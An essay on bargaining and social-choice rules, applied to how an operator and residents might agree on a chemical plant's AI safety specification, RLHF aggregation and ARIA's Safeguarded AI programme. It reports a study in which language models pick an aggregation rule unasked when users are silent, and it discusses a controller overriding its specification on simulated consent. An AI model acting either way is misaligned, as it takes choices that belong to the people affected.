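An axiom covers every case the rule will ever be used for, including unforeseen ones, so agreeing on axioms has some of the advantage of choosing a rule before the cases are known. An axiom also doesn't mention any particular party. "The agreement should not depend on the units in which we measure what people want" doesn't sound like a claim on behalf of operators or residents, and either side could defend it in public without embarrassment.

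A committed utilitarian and a committed egalitarian can also agree on some axioms, because all four rules satisfy symmetry and at least the weak form of efficiency. Agreement on symmetry is already useful, since it excludes a rule that always gives the operator its favourite, which the self-selection test could not do.

However, the axioms that everyone shares can't help people choose among the four rules, because all four satisfy them. People still disagree about whether to require contraction independence or monotonicity, and whether a rule may compare one party's gains with the other's. Those choices determine the rule, so anyone who knows the theorems can work out which axiom serves them and vote for it, just as they could vote for a rule based on the outcome it would give them.

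Suppose the parties have accepted efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The operator will argue for monotonicity, which leads to S2, and the residents will argue for contraction independence, which leads to S3. If the parties have rejected scale invariance instead, the operator should switch to contraction independence, which still allows the utilitarian rule and S1, because strong monotonicity now leads to maximin and S4. So an operator that cares only about the result has no settled view of monotonicity. Parties who don't know the theorems might vote more impartially, but their agreement would be at risk as soon as somebody explained the theorems to them.

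Even symmetry is open to dispute. Kıbrıs notes that it suits parties with equal bargaining power, and that without it, Nash's other axioms lead to weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. If the weights add up to 1, the rule selects S1 when the operator's weight is above 0.80, S2 between about 0.53 and 0.80, S3 between about 0.19 and 0.53, and S4 below that. Both sides can agree to treat the parties alike and still disagree about who the parties are. Treating the operator and the neighbourhood as two equal parties gives the operator a weight of 0.5, which selects S3, while treating the operator as one person among ten gives it a weight of 0.1, which selects S4.

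Stating a position formally does not make it impartial. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, define an axiom as anything that sorts decisions into those that obey it and those that don't, where a decision includes the preferences, the rule and the outcome. One of their examples is someone who wants a conference to choose its best paper by plurality voting, unless their own paper wins, in which case any rule will do. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, write that social choice theorists "rarely reflect on the nature of those axioms themselves". Parties who want axioms that hide who gains have to require this separately.

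### Should an arbitrator's choices be consistent?

The utilitarian rule also has an attractive axiom, Harsanyi's requirement that society's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* applies this requirement to an arbitrator who ranks the possible agreements, including lotteries, and picks the best. It proves that an arbitrator who meets the requirement cannot follow the Nash rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

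One problem is enough for the proof. Suppose one agreement gives the parties (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and they may toss a coin between them. Both rules pick the coin toss, which is worth a half to each party, so the arbitrator must prefer the toss to either agreement. But under expected utility theory, the value of the toss is the average of the two agreements' values, which can't be higher than both. The utilitarian rule avoids this contradiction because it treats the two agreements and the toss as equally good.

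The finding, which the paper calls well known, resembles Diamond's example of two patients who need the same kidney machine. Someone who thinks a fair toss is better than either outcome can treat the proof as a reason to reject the requirement that the arbitrator be rational. Efficiency, symmetry and a rational arbitrator can't all hold if the rule must prefer the equal agreement, though each sounds undeniable.

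The authors keep the rational arbitrator and recommend what they call menu-contingent utilitarianism. It adds up utilities measured by the zero–one rule, with the present controller as the worst option, so it again picks S3 at the plant. The authors also defend a second version, which measures each party's gain against every option conceivable in the setting, available now or not. They recommend the first version for bargaining and the second for policymaking.

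A safety specification could count as either. Under the second version, an unbuildable specification worth 100 to the operator would move the choice to S4, because each unit of the operator's gain would count for less. One worth 100 to the residents would move it to S1. The authors warn that a planner who can freely choose the context can justify almost any decision. Limiting the planner to two versions reduces that freedom but does not remove it.

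### What experts and volunteers do

If knowing the axioms produced agreement, specialists in voting theory should agree more than other people. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) describes a vote at a 2010 workshop in Normandy, where 22 voters were asked which of 18 voting rules was best for electing their town's mayor. They could approve as many rules as they liked.

| Rule | Approvals, out of 22 |
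|---|---|
| Approval voting (vote for as many candidates as you like) | 15 |
| Alternative vote (eliminate the last candidate and transfer votes) | 10 |
| Copeland (most wins in two-way contests) | 9 |
| Kemeny (the ranking with the fewest disagreements) | 8 |
| Plurality | 0 |

Only approval voting had the support of more than half of the experts, who approved between three and four rules each on average. They agreed more about what to reject, since plurality and two obscure rules got no votes.

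This is weak evidence about axioms. Laslier admits that some voters were thinking of a large electorate and others of a city council, that the list of rules was improvised, and that voters had little time to think. The vote also used approval voting, the rule that won, because someone suggested it and nobody proposed anything else. But the voters' later explanations suggest a deeper disagreement about which properties matter most, which knowing each rule's properties didn't settle. Marc Kilgour wanted to maximise total utility and avoid rules under which extra support can hurt a candidate. Antoinette Baujard wanted ballots that express shades of opinion and a count that ordinary citizens can follow.

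Experiments can test whether people without this training behave as the axioms require. In 1975, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had pairs of people bargain over small sums. Pairs who divided a dollar freely split it equally. When one person could receive at most 60 cents, pairs still split it equally, as contraction independence requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given that person about 38 cents. Other pairs divided 60 chips that were worth two cents each to one person and one cent each to the other. Scale invariance and symmetry together require 30 chips each, but these pairs agreed on 20 and 40, which gave each person 40 cents.

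So people's choices satisfied one disputed axiom and violated the one that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both depend on. Maximin, applied to money, predicts all three results. However, there were only 30 pairs, and everyone could compare gains in cents, whereas the operator and the residents have no common measure.

People may also reject an assumption that all four rules share. Kıbrıs explains that bargaining theorists treat two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible gains and disagreement point, whatever the gains consist of. In 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide grapefruit and avocados between two men. When the numbers described how much of a vitamin each man's body could extract from the fruit, about four in five respondents chose the division that gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. When the same numbers described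 how much each man liked the fruit, fewer than a third chose that division. A resident who says that health shouldn't be traded for profit at any exchange rate makes a similar objection, which no axiom in the table expresses.

### Adding up criteria

The political scientist Hannu Nurmi proposed a way to use people's views about criteria even when those views conflict. Each person ranks the criteria, and the Borda count turns the rankings into weights. Each voting rule then gets a score based on the weights of the criteria it satisfies. In another version, people assign the weights directly.

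The answer this gives depends on which criteria are on the list. In a simple version, people approve criteria, and a rule gets one point for each approval of a criterion it satisfies. Suppose the operator approves scale invariance and contraction independence, and nine residents approve both of these and both forms of monotonicity. Maximin wins with 28 points to the Nash rule's 20, even though maximin violates scale invariance, which all ten people approved, and the Nash rule satisfies both of the criteria that everyone approved. Maximin wins because any rule with strong monotonicity also has individual monotonicity, so the residents' concern for monotonicity counts twice. A method that first discarded rules failing the most popular criteria would pick the Nash rule here.

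*Applied Social Choice* observes that judging rules by criteria also treats all those that satisfy a criterion as equivalent, and likewise all those that fail it. A rule that rarely violates an axiom therefore gets the same mark as one that often does. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, calls the method "deeply problematic" because strategic voting can make a rule violate conditions that it satisfies when everyone votes honestly.

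The same thing can happen in bargaining. In the earlier example of dividing £100, the cautious person could raise their share under the Nash rule from about £33 to £50 by pretending to be neutral to risk. The rule still satisfies Nash's axioms for the preferences people report, but the result no longer follows from their actual preferences.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The philosopher Christian List uses "meta-agreement" to mean that people see an issue along the same dimension, such as from left to right, even if they want different positions on it. This is different from agreeing on a rule or its axioms. If people's preferences are also single-peaked along that dimension, majority voting doesn't run into cycles. List and his colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with the help of briefings and experts. They found that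 people's preferences came closer to being single-peaked afterward, mostly on issues they had thought little about before.

The operator and the residents already have this kind of agreement. Both order the four specifications from least to most restrictive, and each likes a specification less the further it is from their own end. This agreement would make majority voting work smoothly in a large town with many different opinions. But it gives these two parties no reason to adopt majority voting, which would produce a tie with one vote on each side.

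### Settling a case without settling the rule

Parties who need only one decision may not have to agree on enough axioms to determine a rule. In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) say that a set of axioms forces an outcome in a particular case if every rule that satisfies the axioms returns that outcome. Suppose the only available specifications gave the operator and the residents (30, 5), (18, 18) and (5, 30). Symmetry and efficiency would force (18, 18), and the parties could adopt it without choosing between the Nash rule and any other.

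The idea grew out of research on explaining decisions. Olivier Cailloux and Endriss studied how to argue for an election result from axioms, and Arthur Boixel and Endriss later defined a justification as a set of axioms plus a step-by-step explanation of why those axioms allow no other result. A losing party that accepts the axioms can check each step, which seems better than being told that a formula produced the answer.

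In most cases the shared axioms don't determine an outcome, so Schmidtlein and Endriss have the group rank sets of axioms from most to least appealing and use the highest-ranked set that determines one in the case at hand. They think this suits high-stakes choices by a small group among a few options, which describes the plant well. But when all four specifications are options, the outcome depends on whether a set containing contraction independence or one containing monotonicity ranks higher, so the parties have to settle the same dispute to agree on the ranking.

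Deciding case by case also has a drawback. A group might rank first the axiom that a Condorcet winner should be chosen, and use the axioms behind the Borda count when there isn't one. One of the Borda axioms is that if two groups would choose the same option when voting separately, they should also choose it when voting together. The combined procedure breaks this axiom, although the group relies on it to justify some of its decisions. Abramowitz and Mattei call the general problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. People who use axioms to decide can end up with decisions that fail those axioms, if the axioms concern the rule as well as its results.

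Partial agreement can still help parties who care only about results. Suppose the operator and the residents expect that one side will win outright if they agree on no axioms, so the specification will be S1 or S4. Van Damme's four conditions exclude both. If the parties think S2 and S3 are equally likely, the operator can expect 23.5 and the residents 12. Both sides do better by accepting the conditions if they put the chance of S1 without agreement between about 23% and 34%. A side that is more confident of winning outright has no reason to accept them.

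## What do AI systems do when nobody has settled the rule?

An AI system that acts for several people has to combine their preferences somehow, even if nobody has told it how. Suppose the chemical plant's operator and the residents stop arguing about rules and let software choose the specification. Each side might send its own agent to negotiate, or both might ask one assistant for a recommendation. The assistant's developer will also have trained it on many people's judgements, which already combines their preferences in a particular way.

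### Agents that follow different rules

Stastny and colleagues studied agents whose owners train them separately before letting them meet. In one test, the agents repeatedly play the concert game, where the utilitarian and egalitarian rules pick different concerts. Some agents aimed to maximize the sum of rewards, and others the sum minus a penalty for inequality. Each agent played its part in the best plan by its own measure and punished a partner that seemed to cheat.

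Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one cooperative outcome. In the concert game, they did slightly worse when they shared a measure and much worse when they didn't.

In a second game, two players collect coins on a grid. They can collect some coins only together, and always cooperating to collect them gives the largest total, but one player gains more from this than the other. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore expects the player who gains less to take an extra coin now and then. In the scores below, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two measures, and 0 is the result if cooperation fails completely.

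| One player accepts | Other player accepts the sum only | Other player accepts the inequality measure only | Other player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequality measure only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement produces 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player holds which view. This is probably because only the player who gains less has anything extra to claim. If that player cares only about the sum, it never takes the extra coin, so there is nothing to dispute, but if it cares about inequality, it can take the coin and its partner can mistake this for cheating. Stastny and colleagues found agents punishing partners who were only following a different impartial measure.

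The agents that accept either measure check for this mistake. When such an agent notices that its partner is following a different measure, it picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only real cheating. Replacing one agent in the worst pairing with one of these flexible agents raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91.

However, a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. An agent that accepts either measure will follow the inequality measure if its partner accepts nothing else, so each owner has a reason to list only the measure that suits them. If both owners do this, they can expect little. Suppose the operator's agent insists on S1 and the residents' agent insists on S4, and that each plan is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could gain by departing from it alone. The operator's agent can then get at most 15, because if it could get more by insisting on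 S1 against a partner committed to S4, S4 would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, the residents' agent can get at most 2. An agent that gets more than this against stubborn partners gives them a reason to be stubborn.

These 2021 experiments used small agents that knew each other's rewards and chose from a list of measures the researchers wrote. Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents could deliberate together about the axioms behind different bargaining rules. But agents that act only for their owners would probably argue over those axioms just as the operator and the residents would.

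### One assistant for two people

When one assistant serves everyone, agents don't clash, but the assistant may end up choosing the rule. Researchers have begun to study language models that serve several people with different interests and levels of authority. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested whether such models choose a rule without asking. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

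Du gave three models the ratings that two people had assigned to five options and asked for one joint recommendation. The study used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings, each from two people who had rated the same five films. In 600 of each 1,000, the utilitarian and maximin rules picked different options. Du gave each model every case in three versions, in which the users said nothing about who should decide how to combine their ratings, kept that decision for themselves, or left it to the model.

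| In cases where the two rules disagreed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option when users said nothing | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended an option when users kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended an option when users delegated it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated choices matching the utilitarian rule, invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
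| Delegated choices matching the utilitarian rule, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other delegated choices matched maximin. In one case, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. When the decision was delegated to them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. If we measure gains from a rating of zero, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would also pick D.

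The near-zero figures mostly reflect the models following an instruction, since the users who kept the decision told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. The models followed it intelligently. They almost always explained which approach led to which option before asking, and when both people had the same favourite they usually just recommended it. When the favourites differed but the utilitarian and maximin rules led to the same option, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in 1% of cases, Qwen in 20% and Claude in 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol's caution is defensible, since some other rule might still lead to a different option.

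The first row matters more for the plant, because people who have never heard of aggregation rules will not think to choose the rule themselves. Two friends choosing a film probably want an answer more than a discussion of bargaining theory. But if the operator and the residents asked which specification to adopt, they could easily mistake the recommendation for a neutral finding. They might also get a different recommendation if they asked again. Repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

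An inability to calculate doesn't explain these results, because the models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which of the two rules to use. The parties can therefore get a predictable answer by naming a rule, but they have not managed to agree on one.

Du's labels show that a choice matches a rule's result, but not whether the model applied the rule. The request that delegated the decision also asked for a brief explanation, which may have changed some choices. Every case involved two people whose numerical ratings Du treated as comparable, so the cases did not test how models would compare a point on the operator's scale with a point on a resident's.

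### The rule inside the training

The choice of rule starts before anyone asks the assistant a question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every training objective of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

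The usual way to fit the scores assumes that the chance of preferring response *y* to response *z* depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when annotators disagree, fitting scores to their comparisons ranks responses by the Borda count, meaning how often a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response. The best-fitting scores make each response's average predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the responses that win more often must have the higher scores.

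Suppose that annotators compare the plant's four specifications, and that 60% of them rank the four as the operator does and 40% as the residents do. S1 wins 60% of its comparisons, S2 53%, S3 47% and S4 40%, so S1 gets the highest score. If the percentages were reversed, S4 would. An even split would give all four the same score, and no split makes S2 or S3 the winner. The result depends on who the annotators are, and if everyone always picks the option they prefer, it doesn't depend on how much each person gains. People may choose less consistently when they care less, in which case the comparisons would contain some information about the strength of their preferences. But Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons still cannot reliably identify the option with the largest total utility.

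The scores also depend on which responses are compared. Suppose annotators compare only S1 and S4, and 60% prefer S1. Someone then adds a copy of S4 with a typing error, which everybody ranks just below the original. S1 still wins 60% of its comparisons, but S4 now wins 40% against S1 and 100% against its copy, so its average rises to 70% and it overtakes S1. This sensitivity to near-duplicates is a known weakness of the Borda count, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. It assumes that people choose almost at random between near-identical responses, which is false here because everybody prefers the original. Somebody also has to decide which responses count as alike.

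Even seemingly routine data cleaning can change the rule. Some developers replace each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. The scores then rank responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is Copeland's rule. In the example with the extra draft, S1 beats both versions of S4 by 60% to 40%, so it would win again.

Real reward models calculate every response's score from the same adjustable parameters, so changing one score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model of this kind can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. Later work on this problem includes *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which studies responses that lie at measurable distances from one another.

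Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training has the same average effect on each person's welfare as letting a randomly drawn annotator decide each question. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's measurable features and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw. Under the random-annotator rule, S1 would beat S4 60% of the time with the 60–40 pool. Halpern and colleagues point out that pushing the language model harder towards high scores can turn such a split into near certainty.

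### Training for the worst-off

Developers could choose another rule on purpose. In MaxMin-RLHF, a method Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer estimates the preferences of different groups of annotators and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This applies the maximin rule to groups instead of individuals.

Finding the worst-off group requires comparisons between groups that the data don't supply. A difference of 1 between two scores means that people choose the higher-scored response about 2.7 times as often as the lower-scored one. A group whose members choose consistently therefore gets more widely spread scores than a group whose members choose erratically, whether or not it cares more. The scores also have no natural zero. Somebody has to decide how to line up the groups' scales before anyone can say which group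 is worst off, just as the maximin rule at the plant depended on the zero point of the residents' utilities.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero of each person's welfare scale at what that person would get if the model chose between responses at random. Using the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model responses, they found that some people fell below zero under pooled training, and also under training to maximise total welfare. They then maximised total welfare subject to a floor that nobody could fall below. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is the highest that everyone can reach at once. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because protecting a small number of people lowered everyone else's welfare. Maximising the total subject to a floor is close to the principle that most of Frohlich and colleagues' groups chose, and it leaves the same question of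 how high to set the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should set it is a governance question they do not address.

Another alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models, each trying to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. It is unrelated to the Nash rule. Without further constraints, it settles on the Condorcet winner if there is one and mixes responses if majority preferences form a cycle. Some papers call this a maximin strategy, but the minimum is over rival models, not over people. If 60% of annotators sided with the operator, it would pick S1 every time.

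When each annotator makes one comparison, no method has a meaningfully smaller worst-case loss of total utility than Nash learning. But a developer who relies on this guarantee has already accepted total utility as the measure of success. The actual Nash rule needs more information, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

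*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that maximin training and Nash learning make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but warns that some of the links to social choice theory rest on preprints rather than settled practice.

### Deciding what to aggregate

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use the theory of voting to handle such disagreements. Lin and Gan (2026), in *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning*, a workshop paper, agree that the theory is relevant but think it shows where aggregation should stop. They would have developers sort the rules for a model's behaviour into three classes before collecting any preferences:

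- Public prohibitions, on which opinion converges, are suitable for aggregation.
- Matters of reasonable disagreement get a default setting that users can change.
- Rules that protect rights or vulnerable people become fixed constraints, with a way to appeal.

Their main argument is that theorems such as Arrow's show that no procedure can combine unrestricted disagreements and still meet minimal democratic conditions. This seems too strong. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, many methods become available once we weaken Arrow's independence condition, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use how much each person gains.

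The proposal has a better defence that doesn't rely on the theorems. A majority of annotators may have no right to decide whether a model should protect a vulnerable minority, however well the developer combines their votes.

For many questions, each user can have their own setting, so nobody needs an aggregation rule. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe other ways to keep disagreement visible. A model can present the range of views that people hold, answer from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. But they accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must choose one action. The plant can run under only one specification, so the operator and the households cannot each choose their own setting.

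That leaves Lin and Gan's other two classes. The residents would want a limit on groundwater contamination to be a fixed constraint. The operator would prefer a vote if it expected to win, and fixed constraints that protect property if it expected to lose. Lin and Gan require the system's designer to state who is authorised to sort the rules into classes, but at the plant the designer probably works for the operator.

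## Could stakeholders agree on a procedure for merging AI safety specifications?

So far the operator and the residents have chosen among four finished specifications. In practice, each side might write its own, and they would have to merge the two before anyone could run the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. But the verifier only checks the controller against the specification it receives, so the parties have to settle their disagreement before verification starts.

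### What merging can mean

The simplest way to merge two specifications is to require the controller to satisfy both. If one is a stricter version of the other, this always produces the stricter one. At the plant, a controller that satisfied S4 would presumably also satisfy S1, S2 and S3, so requiring all four would give the residents their favourite without any bargaining. Accepting any controller that satisfied at least one of the four would give the operator S1.

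A merged specification can also be stricter than either side wanted. Engineers in fields such as nuclear energy often state acceptable risk as a curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. Suppose the operator would accept a fatal accident once in 1,000 years, but one that killed ten or more people only once in a million years, because it would bankrupt the company. The residents would accept a fatal accident once in 10,000 years and one that killed ten or more people once in 100,000 years. A controller that satisfied both sides would have to meet the residents' limit of once in 10,000 years for fatal accidents and the operator's limit of once in a million years for those that killed ten or more.

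Sometimes no controller can satisfy both the residents and the operator. The residents might require a shutdown within a minute of a sensor failure, while the operator forbids such a fast shutdown because it would damage the reactor. The verifier would then reject every controller. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses a similar conflict between people who hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. One way to combine their views is to limit how strongly any value can count, but that misrepresents the people who hold such values.

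Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over several specifications. If S1 and S4 each had a weight of one half, a controller that always satisfied S1 but violated S4 in one run out of five would have a 10% probability of violation. They suggest this because it is hard to write an adequate specification, so the weights express doubt about which one is right. The operator and the residents have no such doubt, so the weights would instead measure how much each side counts, and the two sides would have to bargain over that.

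The parties also cannot tell the controller to maximise the sum or the product of their gains. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. The parties can still use an aggregation rule to choose a limit, and the controller then only has to stay within it.

Their framework would help the parties keep an agreement. Outsiders can inspect a formal specification, and a certificate that anyone can check lets people cooperate with little trust, as verification did for nuclear treaties. The residents wouldn't have to take the operator's word that the controller complied. But Dalrymple and colleagues don't say who should take part in the deliberation they recommend, or what to do if people still disagree afterwards.

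### What ARIA funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up both questions in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. It invited work on how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for differences that deliberation can't remove.

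One of its examples concerned specifications that require a system to reach a goal while avoiding certain states. A method might combine several such specifications into a single score for each possible course of events. Unlike a list of requirements, a score allows success on one party's goal to make up for failure on another's, so its designer has to decide how much weight to give each goal.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams, including one on deliberation about specifications and one, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, on aggregating safety preferences. The programme has since changed direction. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). Its *Funded projects* page lists that part as cancelled and the call on social questions as archived.

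According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as its director. ARIA reviews applications quarterly, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026. The 2024 call promised a £1 million second phase, starting around late 2026, to evaluate effects on society, but it is unclear whether this will go ahead. People seldom disagree about whether software should resist intruders, so cybersecurity will probably give researchers fewer conflicting specifications to merge.

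### Which specifications deserve consent?

Brill's project has supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on which options a society should consent to at all. This question comes before the choice of a single specification. Each voter reports a utility for every option and says which options they approve of. The method can return one option, several or none, and the final choice comes later.

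Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent: too few people approve of the option, it imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For minorities, they adapt an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin. A group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if every member disapproves of it and

$$\frac{b}{m} > 1 - \frac{s}{n}$$

where *m* is the number of options and *b* is the number that every member of the group prefers to this one. Larger groups can block more options, and one can always name the group responsible for an exclusion.

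Suppose each side at the plant has one vote, the operator approves of everything except S4, and the residents approve of everything except S1. The residents can block S1 because they prefer three of the four specifications to it, and ¾ is more than ½. The operator can block S4 in the same way. S2 and S3 remain, as they did under van Damme's conditions. The blocking test uses only rankings and approvals, so multiplying the residents' utilities by ten would not change the result.

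The method still lets through options that few people like. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, that replaces *n* with the number of people who approve of the option, so its opponents have more power when fewer people approve. Suppose a town of 100 people is voting on the four specifications, and everyone except the plant's close neighbours approves of S1. Blocking S1 would take 51 neighbours under majority approval, 26 under the first method and 21 under the variant. If only 15 people live close enough to be in danger, none of the three rules protects them, because the rules count people and ignore how much each has at stake.

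Dong and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any of them unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, majority approval let through a response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the first veto method let through a response that fewer than half approved of. The variant made neither mistake in any dataset, as their theorems guarantee. But 175 of the 319 cases had a response that everyone approved of, and in at least 132 of these the variant also let through others that some people rejected, though a further step removes them.

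The results suggest that these faults are common, so the choice of method matters in practice. They don't show whether people would accept the methods or how well the methods would work on formal safety specifications.

Many specifications set a numerical limit, and because the veto depends on what share of the options a group rejects, whoever chooses the scale for measuring that share decides how much protection a group's votes give it. Suppose the options are all the yearly accident risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and the residents hold half of the votes, so they can block the worst half of the range. On an ordinary scale, they can exclude risks above about one in 2,000. On a logarithmic scale, which engineers often use for small risks, they can exclude risks above about one in 32,000.

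### Can someone else choose the procedure?

Baum argues that the designers of an AI system cannot avoid such choices by having the system learn what society wants, or "let the AI figure it out". They have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A system could help revise these decisions later, but it would do so through a process the designers had already set up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which began in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

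How preferences are measured can change the result as much as how they are combined. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the yearly rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Suppose S1 would damage the plant's groundwater in 30 years, and the residents would value the loss at 10 when it happened. Today the loss would count as 64 at a rate of −6%, 10 at zero, 2.3 at 5% and nothing at an infinite rate.

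Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether an AI system follows society's views at all. That seems right, but it is a reason to make them openly rather than to stop consulting people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) suggests that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much weight each group gets. The parties would still need to agree on who appoints the council, but that might be easier than agreeing on the weights, since each party could reject candidates it thought biased.

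The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in 2020 that AI systems should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. People could find these principles by choosing behind a veil of ignorance, or through what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same principle for different reasons. For example, the operator might support a limit on groundwater contamination to avoid lawsuits, and the residents to protect their wells. Such a consensus requires no exchange rate or attitude to risk, but it settles only questions on which people already agree. For the rest, ARIA's call cites Conitzer and colleagues, who recommend methods from social choice theory, but the parties then have to choose among them.

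### Letting a model simulate the agreement

An AI system could instead work out what the parties would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that systems approximate the agreement that ideal bargainers would reach. In ordinary cases, a system would use methods that take little computation, such as following existing rules, and it would simulate bargaining in unusual or important cases.

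Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases about AI agents. In half of them, everyone involved would benefit only if the agent broke a common rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when it could not reach the colleague to ask. Models told to follow rules did badly on these cases. Those told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers, and those told to choose a method first used an intermediate amount of effort. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test shows that models can follow this reasoning but not that the people affected would accept the results.

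The approach also assumes a rule for combining preferences, which is what the operator and the residents disagree about. Levine and colleagues measure the ideal agreement by the Nash product, although they mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as an alternative. A simulation would pick S3 under the Nash product and S2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Du's audit suggests that a model may choose a rule by itself if it isn't given one, so the parties should at least specify which rule to use.

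Their formula for deciding how much effort to spend subtracts the cost of each method from the Nash product, so the choice of method depends on the units of utility. Suppose a rule of thumb picks S2 at no cost, and a simulation that costs 50 picks S3. The rule of thumb scores 270 and the simulation 230, so the system uses the rule of thumb. If we multiply the residents' utilities by ten, the scores become 2,700 and 2,750, and the system runs the simulation. Subtracting the cost therefore removes the Nash rule's main advantage, which is that nobody needs to compare units.

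Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining is particularly important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. Choosing a plant's safety specification is one such situation. Simulations could still help the parties find proposals worth discussing, but a controller that broke its specification because it had simulated the residents' consent would defeat the purpose of the verifier.

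### A procedure in five stages

One could combine these proposals into a single procedure:

1. A regulator decides who takes part and how many votes each party has.
2. The parties agree on properties that an acceptable result must have, and drop the specifications that lack them.
3. They choose a rule for picking among the specifications that are left.
4. They fix in advance what will happen if they fail to agree.
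5. They set a date for a review and the conditions for holding one earlier.

**Who takes part.** If the operator and each of nine residents have one vote, the operator can no longer block S4, because one vote in ten is too few to block even its least favourite of four options. But S2 and S3 are the only specifications that everyone approves of. If the parties also agree that unanimously approved options exclude all others, S2 and S3 remain whether there are two votes or ten. This is encouraging, because the number of seats has changed the result under several other rules. However, if even one resident rejected S2, only S3 would remain.

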